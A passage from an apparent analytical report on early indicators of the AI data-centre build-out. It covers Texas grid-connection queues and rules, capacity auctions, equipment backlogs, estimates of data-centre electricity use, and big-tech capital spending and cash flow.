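The security is enough to deter someone with an information form and no investors, but it is small for a company planning to spend about $30 billion on a 1 GW campus. Under a March 2026 proposal that Vegas summarises, only 20% of it would be refundable. A company that posted security for five such sites and abandoned four would lose $160 million, or about half a percent of the cost of the site it built. Large companies could therefore still afford to secure more sites than they build.

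Developers seem to have found the study and modelling requirements at least as hard to meet as the financial ones. ERCOT (2026) received 41 requests for exceptions to the Batch Zero rules, of which 21 sought exemption from the study requirement and nine concerned the deadline for financial security. ERCOT had also reviewed 290 computer models of how sites would behave on the grid and found only about 18% acceptable at the first attempt. A company can fix a faulty model, so the low acceptance rate is better evidence of how ready the projects are than of whether they are real.

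ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026 put peak demand in 2032 at 367,790 MW, more than four times the record at the time, with over 250,000 MW of it from large projects. ERCOT considers the figure wrong. Under a further rule, after 2026 it will include a large customer in its forecast only if the customer has signed an agreement that meets the new standards. The forecast could then fall by tens or hundreds of gigawatts even if no developer cancels a project.

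Other proposed rules would make an unused connection more expensive to hold. A draft standard agreement, open for comment until 14 December 2026, would make large customers pay the full cost of their connection facilities, base a minimum bill on the power they had contracted for, and let ERCOT reassign their capacity in some circumstances. These terms would be a better test of a developer's confidence than an entry fee, because a developer that overestimated its demand would keep paying for the mistake after the site connected.

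The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission is also changing the process, and issued an order on large-consumer connections in 2026. Interconnection.fyi's *Amazon Goes Nuclear in ERCOT, Virginia Weighs Overhaul to Transmission Funding* links to several commentaries on the order. Any new entry requirement makes the figures before and after it inconsistent, so comparisons across the change need to follow the same projects or the same stage of development.

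### Discounting the queue

A simple way to correct for unlikely projects is to multiply each class by the share that might be built:

Expected power = Σ (requested power in a class × probability of completion)

The probabilities below are illustrative assumptions. In the central case, the probability is 45% for base load, because about 44% of the power ERCOT had approved was in use by June. It is 15% for studied load, close to the historical completion rate for generators, and 3% for the excluded projects, which is a guess.

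| Case | Base load | Studied load | Excluded | Expected power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 5% | 0% | 26 GW |
| Central | 45% | 15% | 3% | 58 GW |
| High | 80% | 40% | 10% | 135 GW |

In the central case, base load contributes 29.9 GW, studied load 19.2 GW and the excluded projects 9.1 GW. The total of 58.2 GW, which includes sites already running, is about 12% of the requested power, but it would still be a large addition to a grid with a 91 GW peak.

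The high estimate is about five times the low one. For a quantity that doubles every ten months, that equals almost two years of growth, so the calculation can't date the build-out precisely. It is more useful for interpreting changes in the queue, and it shows that progress between stages is a better indicator than the total. If new deposits caused 200 GW of excluded projects to be withdrawn, the queue would shrink by 40% but the expected power would fall by only 6 GW. If 20 GW of studied load advanced to base load, the expected power would rise by 6 GW with no change in the size of the queue.

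### Texas stops approving connections

On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of every data centre in the grid connection queue (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). ERCOT suspended Batch Zero the same day and stopped approving grid power for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Seventeen such sites, with a combined eventual demand of 6,608 MW, needed only that approval to connect by the end of the year.

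Abbott extended the restrictions on 21 September by telling the state's environmental agency to halt data centre permits, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed approvals for large data centres. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December, a week before the regulator discusses them.

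The pause does not cover sites between 25 and 75 MW. In April ERCOT counted 157 data centres and cryptocurrency mines of that size in its queue, requesting almost 8.8 GW. If the restrictions last, developers may split projects or choose smaller sites, and a count limited to 75 MW and above would not show the shift.

A pause also makes the monthly approvals misleading. They could drop to zero while construction continues, then jump when the state lifts the restrictions. An analyst who saw only the jump might mistake it for an acceleration. Averaging approvals over the whole period, or dating sites by when they were physically ready, would avoid this.

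The stability checks suggest that a lot of demand is close to connecting. Before the pause, ERCOT expected 3.9 GW of large consumers to energise in the last quarter of 2026, another 2.0 GW in the first quarter of 2027 and potentially 6.9 GW in the second. The total of 12.7 GW in nine months is more than all the power ERCOT had approved by June. Meeting that schedule would be a marked acceleration in connections, though electricity use would rise more slowly as the sites filled up.

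The audit should help show how realistic the schedule is. ERCOT based its conditional classifications partly on developers' own declarations, but it can now ask for purchase orders, delivery schedules, building contracts and proof of a customer. It may also inspect sites that want power before April 2027. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) warns that projects failing verification may lose their place. Although passing wouldn't guarantee completion, the share of base load that passes would be much better evidence for the 45% in the central case than a comparison with sites that connected years ago.

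### Registers and auctions elsewhere

PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, serves the world's largest concentration of data centres, in northern Virginia. In early 2025 it forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for about 30 GW of that growth. PJM builds this forecast partly from what local utilities expect, so a developer who approaches several utilities about the same project can inflate it.

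PJM also holds capacity auctions, in which power plants and other suppliers sell a promise to be available in a future year. Unlike a connection request, the result commits somebody to pay:

| Delivery year starting in June | Price per megawatt per day |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 |
| 2025 | $269.92 |
| 2026 | $329.17 |
| 2027 | $333.44 |

These prices apply to most of PJM's territory. They rose more than ninefold between 2024 and 2025, partly because of higher demand, but also because old power plants were closing and PJM had lowered its estimate of how much many plants could supply in an emergency. The last two prices reached a cap, so they don't show how much more buyers would have paid. When an auction reaches its cap, the capacity shortage is the more useful figure. In the auction for 2027, held in December 2025, PJM fell about 6.6 GW short of its reliability target.

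Virginia may follow Texas in studying large consumers' projects in groups. In July 2026, Virginia's chief energy officer intervened in a case involving Dominion, the state's largest utility, to ask for such studies, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*.

Requests have surged in Great Britain too, so American rules cannot be the only cause. The British queue of large electricity consumers grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, more than twice the country's peak demand. The energy regulator, Ofgem, has also raised concerns about speculative applications. The queue tripled in seven months, far faster than anyone could build data centres. Neither queue is evidence that construction has sped up nearly as much.

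### Money for lines and substations

Network upgrades respond more slowly than connection requests, but they involve real spending. In the first half of 2026, ERCOT endorsed $12.1 billion of transmission projects, and at the end of June it was reviewing another $22.5 billion. At the start of February, Texas had $32.6 billion of projects at stages from engineering to construction, and utilities planned to complete about $7.5 billion of them by the end of the year. At that pace, the existing projects would take about four years to finish.

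Endorsements indicate new capacity long before it is built, while completions show that the grid can carry more power. Comparing the two helps locate delays. If endorsements doubled and completions stayed flat for several years, plans would be growing faster than the grid.

Utilities' investment plans cover more of the country but are less specific. US investor-owned utilities planned to spend more than $1.1 trillion from 2025 to 2029, according to their trade association. That total includes replacing old equipment, protecting lines from storms and fires, and connecting new power plants. Because the figures are in dollars, they also rise if substations become more expensive. Miles of line and the capacity of new transformers would be better measures of physical expansion.

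### Turbines, transformers and full order books

A new data centre may need a new power plant as well as a grid connection. Requests to connect gas plants in Texas rose from 60.7 GW in February 2026 to 77.6 GW in June. Many of these plants, like many of the proposed data centres, will not be built. Applicants had already withdrawn about 35% of the gas projects proposed to a state support fund, and Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* lists turbine shortages among the reasons they gave.

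GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. Customers can place a firm order or pay to reserve a production slot. Reservations are less certain than orders, since a customer may give up its slot, but both are tied to equipment that has to be built. GE Vernova had about 83 GW of orders and reservations at the end of 2025 and planned to produce around 20 GW a year from the middle of 2026. At that rate, the total would take about four years to build.

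A longer wait for equipment doesn't by itself show that demand has grown, because production may have fallen. Suppose a factory delivers 20 GW of turbines a year and has 60 GW of orders, so a new customer waits three years. If orders double to 120 GW, the wait becomes six years. If a parts shortage halves production instead, the wait also becomes six years, with no increase in orders.

Prices would probably rise in both cases. Deliveries distinguish them:

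| Change | Price | Deliveries | Factory expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand grows and factories have room | Stable or rising | Rising | Possible |
| Demand grows and factories are full | Rising | Flat at first | Likely if makers expect it to last |
| Production breaks down | Rising | Falling | Unlikely; makers repair existing lines |
| Demand weakens | Stable or falling | Steady until the backlog runs out | Makers delay or cancel it |

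Factory expansion is especially informative because the manufacturer risks its own money. Turbine makers have reason to be cautious, since the end of an American gas boom in the early 2000s left them with too much capacity. In 2025 Mitsubishi Heavy Industries said it would aim to double its turbine production over two years, and GE Vernova planned to increase its output from 20 to about 24 GW a year by 2028. These plans suggest that manufacturers expect strong demand to last. But GE Vernova's increase is only about 20%, so its turbine supply would grow far more slowly than connection requests in Texas have.

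Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are a separate bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US delivery time for large power transformers at 128 weeks and estimated that their price had risen 77% since 2019. With that delivery time, a transformer ordered in late 2026 would arrive in the spring of 2029.

Wind farms, solar parks, factories and ageing networks also need transformers, so long delivery times are only weak evidence of AI growth. Shorter delivery times would be ambiguous too. If shipments were rising, the likely explanation would be new transformer factories, and data centres could connect sooner. If shipments and prices were both falling, customers would probably be ordering less.

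## Electricity generation and consumption statistics

Grid queues and equipment orders show how much power developers hope to use. Data centres' actual use is hard to find in electricity statistics. Most countries sort customers into broad classes, such as homes, businesses and factories, and usually count data centres as businesses, so analysts have to estimate their share.

### Three ways to estimate data-centre electricity use

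The most common method starts from equipment. Analysts work out how many servers are installed from several years of shipments, then multiply:

Energy = number of servers × average power per server × PUE × hours

One million chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems need about 2.09 GW, including the rest of each server. With a PUE of 1.3 and an average load of 70%, they use about 16.7 TWh a year. Any error in the assumed load changes the total by the same percentage.

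According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) relies on server shipments and satellite images of 93 large AI sites. It puts the world's data-centre capacity at 120 GW, which would use 1,051 TWh a year at full load. The IEA estimates that actual use in 2025 was 46% of that, and the share would rise to 54% in 2026 if use grew as fast as in 2025. Assuming a 70% load across all data centres would give 736 TWh, about 50% more than the IEA's estimate for 2025. Actual use is below capacity partly because operators fill new buildings gradually, and many ask for a larger connection than they need at first.

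The second method uses utilities' sales records. It works well in Ireland, where data centres use around 20% of metered electricity, according to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*. Elsewhere, utilities may know which large customers run data centres but not publish their total consumption. Sales records also don't separate out the consumption of a server room that shares a meter with the rest of its building, such as one in a hospital.

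Company reports are the third source. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a 2026 IEA report by Spencer and Singh, adds up the electricity use of Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. The total was 110 TWh in 2024, 20% more than in 2023 and about a quarter of the world's data-centre electricity use. But Amazon's figure is inferred from its water use, and in spring 2026 the latest full-year data were still for 2024. Company reports are therefore more useful for checking old estimates than for spotting new changes.

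### The IEA's figures and projections

The IEA estimated that data centres used 415 TWh worldwide in 2024, about 1.5% of all electricity, and that their consumption had grown 12% a year over the previous five years (Down To Earth, *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*). Its estimate for 2025 is 485 TWh, or 17% more. This meets this report's definition of an acceleration because the doubling time fell from about six years to four and a half.

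Part of the acceleration in data centre electricity use may come from AI-focused sites making up a growing share of the total. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that electricity use at these sites grew 50% in 2025. If they started at a fifth of the total and their use grew 50% a year while the rest grew 8%, total use would grow 16.4% in the first year and 18.8% in the second, even though neither group's growth rate had changed.

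The IEA's projections for 2030 have changed little:

| Published | Starting point | Projection for 2030 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 415 TWh in 2024 | 945 TWh | 14.7% |
| Spring 2026 | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh | 14.4% |
| November 2026 | 485 TWh in 2025 | 1,000 TWh | 15.6% |

The first projection is the Base Case in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, and the last comes from its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The November revision adds about 5%, equal to only four months of growth. All three growth rates are below 2025's 17%, so the IEA's central view is for growth to slow slightly.

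Shortages of memory, chip packaging, electrical equipment and grid connections may limit how fast data-centre electricity use can grow. Spencer and Singh cite analysts who think memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. In Lift-Off, the IEA's most optimistic scenario from 2025, data-centre electricity use triples between 2024 and 2030, which is growth of about 20% a year. Several years of growth well above 20% would be faster than anything the IEA modelled.

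### American estimates and a proposed survey

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, excluding cryptocurrency mining. The IEA's figure for 2024 is around 180 TWh. Because the two figures are for different years, they may be less consistent than they look. If US use grew 17% between 2023 and 2024, the laboratory's estimate would imply 206 TWh for 2024, 14% above the IEA's figure.

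In its 2026 long-term outlook, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) attributes about 7% of commercial electricity use in 2025 to servers alone. The US commercial sector buys a little over 1,400 TWh a year, so this share is roughly 100 TWh. Adding 40% for cooling, storage and networks brings the total to only about 140 TWh. The EIA's figure is therefore probably too low or based on a narrower definition of servers.

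Projections differ even more. The Berkeley researchers expected data centres to use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity by 2028. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) cites this range to argue for better data.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has started to collect data on data centres' energy use. In March 2026 it launched three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and identified 196 companies to survey (EIA (2026)). On 27 November it proposed Form EIA-872, an annual national survey of every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year and will take comments on the proposal until 26 January 2027.

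The proposal doesn't state whether companies would have to respond. The EIA's administrator had earlier told senators that the pilots were a step towards a mandatory survey (EIA). But the agency lost a similar dispute in 2024, when it stopped a survey of cryptocurrency miners after two companies sued (Reuters, *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*).

The survey would run in 2027 and cover 2026. A growth rate needs two years of data, so the first one could not appear before 2028. That is too late for an early warning, but analysts could use it to see which existing estimates were right and to correct the faster series. Two other changes may help sooner. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that federal regulators have approved a register of customers that use more than 50 MW, and that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring the EIA to add computing sites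 to its regular survey of utilities.

### Growth in total electricity

World electricity use reached 28,600 TWh in 2025, 3% more than in 2024. An increase of that size is about 830 TWh, of which data centres contributed 70 TWh, or 8%. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts faster growth in the next two years. The table combines its forecasts with the national figures in Industrial Info Resources' *IEA* (2026):

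| Area | 2026 | 2027 | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3.6% | 3.8% | Industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning, data centres |
| China | 5.5% | 5.4% | Manufacturing, charging of electric vehicles |
| United States | 1.8% | 3.0% | Data centres, manufacturing |

Most of the new supply is renewable. The IEA expects solar output to rise by about 600 TWh in 2026, matching the record increase of 2025, and total renewable output to grow by more than 8%. In the United States, the EIA expected solar generation to grow 21% in 2026 and 18% in 2027 (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*). In March, the EIA had forecast that US coal generation would fall 7% in 2026.

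IEA head Fatih Birol expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity over the next decade, up from 5,000 GW over the last one, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). Renewables would contribute almost 4,800 GW of that between 2026 and 2031. Generation grows more slowly than capacity when much of the new capacity is solar. A 1 GW data centre running at 70% of capacity uses 6.1 TWh a year. A solar farm that averages 20% of its maximum output supplies 1.75 TWh a year per gigawatt, so matching the data centre's annual use would take about 3.5 GW of solar panels.

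Fast growth in electricity generation isn't enough to identify AI-driven growth. China's generation was growing rapidly long before large language models existed. The country uses somewhat more than 10,000 TWh a year, so growth of 5.5% adds over 550 TWh, more than all the data centres in the world used in 2025. If Chinese data centres used 100 TWh and their use grew 20% in a year, they would add only 0.2 percentage points to growth in the country's electricity use.

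### When would data centres become visible?

Data centres affect national growth in proportion to their size:

Contribution to growth = share of electricity × growth rate of data centres

Data centres account for about 5% of US electricity use. Growth of 17% in their use therefore adds about 0.85 percentage points to national growth, which is a lot when total use has been growing about 2% a year. The effect is still hard to see in a single year, because a hot summer, a mild winter or a weak year for steel can move the national total by a percentage point or more. The IEA, for example, attributes India's weak growth in electricity demand in 2025 mainly to the weather.

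To stand out, a change should be at least twice the ordinary variation. The extra growth that data centres would need is then:

Extra growth = 2 × ordinary variation ÷ share of electricity

The variations below (one standard deviation of annual growth) are assumptions, chosen to be roughly realistic:

| Area | Data centres' share | Ordinary variation | Extra data-centre growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
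| World | 1.7% | 1 point | About 120 points |
| United States | 5% | 1.5 points | 60 points |
| Ireland | 20% | 2 points | 20 points |
| Virginia | 25% | 2 points | 16 points |

In the United States, growth in data-centre electricity use would have to jump from 17% to 77% before the change showed clearly in a single year's national total. In Virginia, a jump from 17% to 33% would be enough. A search for an early signal should therefore begin with the few places where data centres are concentrated, including the six US states where they already use more than 10% of the electricity supply.

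Averaging growth over several years also makes extra data-centre growth easier to detect, because the effects of weather largely cancel out. If weather causes all the ordinary variation, only the first and last years affect the error, which falls from 1.5 points to 0.3 over five years. Extra data-centre growth of 12 points would then be visible in the US total. If the variation comes from independent changes in industry each year, the extra growth would have to be about 27 points to be visible. In both cases, the change would be detected only years after it began.

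Revisions can hide data-centre growth in total electricity use as much as the weather does. In January 2026 the EIA forecast that US electricity use would grow 1% that year (Rigzone, *EIA Launches Pilot Studies to Assess Data Center Energy Demand*, 2026), and by September its forecast was 2%. The difference is about 40 TWh, more than US data centres add in a year. The IEA's figure for world use in 2025 rose from 28,200 TWh (Down To Earth, *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*) to 28,600 TWh a few months later. That revision was nearly six times the year's growth in data-centre use.

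### Power that bypasses the grid

Some data centres generate their own electricity, usually by burning gas. Utilities' sales figures exclude this power because utilities don't sell it. Statistics on total generation may include it, depending on whether the plant's operator has to report its output. The EIA asked about on-site generation in its pilot surveys, so the results may give a first idea of how much the existing statistics miss.

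The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A site without a grid connection needs spare engines or turbines to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load, and the IEA estimates that developers have to install 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs. The projected plants could therefore serve 8.8 to 20.8 GW of demand, or 54 to 128 TWh a year at an average load of 70%.

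If the statistics left out all the electricity from data centres' own power plants, they would understate US electricity growth by about 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year between now and 2030. At the upper end, they would omit most of data centres' contribution to growth. The error would increase as grid connections became scarcer, because more developers would build their own plants. Utility sales could therefore stay flat even while data centres were being built rapidly.

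Plans overstate how much generation will be built, as they do in grid queues. In August 2026 the IEA counted about 180 GW of proposed US gas plants linked to data centres, both on-site and elsewhere. Earlier in the year, it tracked on-site projects by satellite and found that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. Gas deliveries and air-quality permits offer a better check, since even a plant that isn't connected to the grid needs fuel.

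### The false alarm of 1999

Concern about computers' electricity use predates the AI boom. In *Dig More Coal – the PCs Are Coming*, published in *Forbes* on 31 May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and all computers and related equipment about 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half of the grid's output within a decade.

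Huber and Mills counted equipment and multiplied by its power, much as analysts do today. They were right that the number of internet users and servers was growing very fast, but they overestimated the power each device used. They assumed that a typical personal computer with its accessories needed about 1,000 watts, while a computer and monitor of that time drew closer to 150. They made similar errors for larger machines and network equipment.

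Later in 1999, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked each assumption and concluded that the estimate for the internet was about eight times too high. Their correction put the internet's share of US electricity near 1%. A fuller study from the same laboratory in 2001 used measurements of how much power devices drew and how long people left them on. It found that all US office and network equipment used about 74 TWh a year, or 2% of the country's electricity. Including telephone equipment and electronics manufacturing raised this to 3%.

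By then investment analysts and politicians had repeated the higher figures. California's power shortages in 2000 and 2001 helped the figures spread, although the shortages had other causes. Measuring the equipment exposed the error almost at once, but national statistics could not settle the argument quickly because total US electricity use kept rising until 2007. In the early years, the forecast didn't look absurd to someone who watched only the total.

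The longer record contradicted the forecast even more strongly. US electricity demand was flat between 2010 and 2019, while video streaming, smartphones and cloud computing spread to most of the population. Data centres took about 2% of US electricity in 2010. In a 2020 article in *Science*, Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues estimated that computing in the world's data centres had grown about 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use had risen only 6%. Electricity use rose so little because companies had moved work from half-idle servers in office basements to large, well-run data centres, and because servers had improved.

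### Is this time different?

Mills now leads the National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), whose paper *The Rise of AI* makes a new version of the argument. *The Rise of AI* estimates that the United States will need 75 to 100 GW of new generating capacity for AI by 2030, and up to 1,000 TWh more electricity a year for digital uses by the early 2030s. It also argues that AI will make people richer and that richer people use more energy. If US productivity grew 2.2% a year instead of the official forecast of 1.4%, the economy would produce an extra $10 trillion over a decade and use extra energy equal to five billion barrels of oil. The NCEA expects this extra energy use to be far greater than AI's own.

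The NCEA's figures are hard to reconcile. Running continuously, 100 GW of power plants produce 876 TWh a year, so existing plants would have to supply part of the 1,000 TWh. Burning five billion barrels of oil releases about 8,500 TWh of heat. If AI's electricity use rose evenly to 1,000 TWh a year over the decade, it would total about 5,000 TWh, and gas plants with 50% efficiency would burn about 10,000 TWh of fuel to generate it. By these figures, powering AI would take slightly more energy than the extra wealth would. The IEA projects much less growth, about 500 TWh of additional use worldwide by 2030.

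Still, the case for rapid growth is much stronger now than in 1999, because Huber and Mills had no evidence comparable to today's. Current estimates start from equipment whose power needs are well known, and several methods put data centres' electricity use at hundreds of terawatt-hours. *Data Centers Drove Half Of All Growth In US Electricity Use* reproduces an IEA review that attributes half of the increase in US electricity use in 2025 to data centres.

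Efficiency gains have offset growth in data centres' electricity use before, and many expect them to do so again, but people have also started giving AI much harder work. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. However, generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

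A comparison with the 2010s suggests why efficiency gains haven't been enough so far to stop electricity use from growing. Between 2010 and 2018, the energy needed per unit of computing fell about 20% a year while computing grew about 26% a year, so the two nearly cancelled out. Energy per operation on AI hardware now falls faster, by almost 30% a year, but the computing power of the AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year. Some of the old savings are also one-off. Lowering the PUE from 1.3 to 1.1 would save 15% of a site's electricity, roughly one year's growth, and the PUE can't go below 1.

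Efficiency gains could still keep electricity use below the forecasts if demand for AI computing slowed. They also make electricity use a weaker measure of AI's economic role, because AI could do much more work next year with only modestly more power. Major AI companies reported a fivefold rise in revenue over roughly the period in which electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50%, so revenue per unit of electricity more than tripled.

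### Where total generation gives early notice

National electricity generation is a late indicator of the data-centre build-out. Chip sales, permits and satellite images all show it earlier, and most of a data centre's demand is hard to detect in the national total. Local figures can be coincident indicators. For example, Virginia's electricity use should rise within months of new sites starting up, provided they use the grid.

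Generation is also a late indicator of growth led by software and office work. Spencer and Singh estimate that an AI boost to economic growth could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1–4%. Spread over a decade, that is 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year, well within ordinary variation. AI might also save energy, for instance by running factories more efficiently. The IEA puts the potential saving at about 3% of the energy that people and businesses use. The two effects could cancel out, so an economy could become considerably more productive without this showing in energy statistics.

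In an expansion of physical production, by contrast, factories that build robots, machines and more factories would need electricity before their products added much to output. The growth models discussed earlier imply that energy use would grow by over 25% a year in an explosion that includes such factories. Long before growth reached that rate, a rise in world electricity growth from 3.6% to 8% would exceed ordinary variation within a year. Grid operators in many countries publish demand daily or hourly, so electricity would be a faster indicator than GDP.

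Such a jump could still have another cause, like a recovery from recession or a rapid switch to electric cars. Total energy use helps rule out electric cars, because switching from petrol to electricity raises electricity use and lowers oil use. Industrial electricity use also helps rule them out, so it is more informative than the national total, particularly if it rose in several countries at once while oil and gas use were rising too.

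## Investment accounts and asset prices

A data centre uses little electricity until it opens, but its owner starts paying for the building and the chips long before that. The largest American technology companies report this spending within about five weeks of the end of each quarter, as part of their capital expenditure (capex). Some economists also treat capex as evidence of how much profit managers expect from AI, because managers are risking their shareholders' money.

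### Capex has accelerated

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| Year | Capex | Growth | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $150 billion | −3% | None |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 51% | 20 months |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 69% | 16 months |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 98% | 12 months |
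| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 44% | 23 months |

The 2026 figure combines analysts' forecasts for Microsoft with the other companies' own forecasts. No company has published a formal forecast for 2027, so the Wachters estimated that year's figure from contracts and other commitments.

Capex growth has accelerated, with the doubling time falling from 20 months to 12. Part of the jump in 2026 probably comes from accounting, because the 2025 total uses Microsoft's financial year, which ended in June, and so misses the rise in its spending later that year. A Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), compares the same months of both years for all the companies except Oracle. They spent $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 93% more than a year earlier, so most of the acceleration appears to be real. But growth in the computing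 power of the chips sold has not accelerated since 2024. Higher prices for memory and electrical equipment may explain some of the difference, and companies pay for land and buildings before the chips arrive.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the same four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for 2026 total $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered capacity to it late, which suggests slow supply rather than weak demand.

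For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion, about 37% more than in 2026, though that would be slower growth than in 2026. Newer builders could add a lot. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, says SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, with the 2027 money going to its Colossus data centres. Adding SpaceX to the Wachters' totals raises spending growth in 2027 from 44% to 62%.

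### Spending that capex misses

Companies define capex slightly differently. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter by Fitzgerald's count, which includes finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases). CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) gives $77.3 billion and Finance.ua gives $75.8 billion. The differences are small compared with growth of over 100% in a year.

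Capex also includes things unrelated to AI. Only about 65% of Amazon's spending that quarter was for its cloud business, and much of the rest paid for warehouses and deliveries.

The omissions are larger. Meta owns only 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029. Some of Oracle's customers buy the chips themselves and have Oracle install them. The Wachters also leave out xAI and four smaller cloud companies, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. Including these five companies would have raised that year's total by 10%.

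Commitments are an earlier indicator than capex. The value of leases that Microsoft had signed but not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, a doubling time of a little over eight months. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to buy $924 billion of equipment, capacity, energy and other supplies, more than four times its capex for the year. Meta had commitments of about $825 billion, according to Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026).

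Adding up commitments would count some projects twice. If Meta agrees to rent computers from a cloud company, the same machines may appear in Meta's commitments and in the cloud company's orders for chips. Commitments also cover many years, and companies can sometimes renegotiate them.

Epoch AI estimates a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. With a PUE of 1.3, that equals about $29 billion per gigawatt of facility power, close to the $30 billion quoted earlier for a whole site. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $755 billion would pay for about 20 GW of IT power if all of it went into AI data centres. The capacity would come online over several years, because some of the money spent in 2026 is for sites that will open later.

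### Running out of spare cash

Until recently the companies could pay for data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate. The cash left after capex, called free cash flow, can be used to pay dividends, buy back shares or repay debt. Epoch AI had projected that capex would overtake operating cash flow.

It did so in the third quarter of 2026:

| Company | Capex | Free cash flow |
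|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |

Together the four companies' capex exceeded their operating cash flow by about $26 billion. Over the first nine months capex was 99.7% of operating cash flow, up from 64% a year earlier. Free cash flow over the last twelve months was still positive, but it fell to $62 billion from $209 billion a year before. Amazon's capex is much higher relative to its cash flow than the other companies'. Amazon (2026) reports operating cash flow of $168.3 billion over twelve months and an outflow of $42.4 billion after capex, so it invested about 25% more than it generated.

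The companies have made up the difference partly by returning less to shareholders. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025. The companies have also raised money from outside investors. The five companies in the Wachters' data issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities. Meta launched an offering of $35 billion and planned to sell up to $60 billion more. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom offered to buy up to $5 billion of Meta's shares, which would help finance a customer for their chips.

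After the third-quarter results, the four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value. Alphabet's shares fell about 13%, though its advertising revenue had also disappointed. Microsoft was the only one with positive free cash flow, and its share price was roughly unchanged.

Reliance on outside funding makes capex easier to interrupt, because a company that needs new money every quarter has to keep persuading investors to provide it. A company with spare cash can keep building even if its shareholders object. Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, around $163 billion more than their operations would generate. The interest rates they pay and the success of their share sales are therefore becoming early indicators of capex.

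### How construction raises GDP

GDP is the value of what a country produces. Statisticians can calculate it from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company builds a data centre in the United States for $38 billion, and 65% of the cost is servers and networking equipment, the same share as in Alphabet's recent spending. Investment rises by $38 billion. If all that equipment comes from abroad, imports rise by $24.7 billion, so GDP rises by $13.3 billion. Imports are subtracted because investment includes the foreign equipment, which wasn't produced in the United States.

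This boost doesn't depend on the computers being used, but it raises growth only as long as construction keeps increasing. If the company builds an identical site the following year, GDP stays at its new level and the data centres add nothing more to growth.

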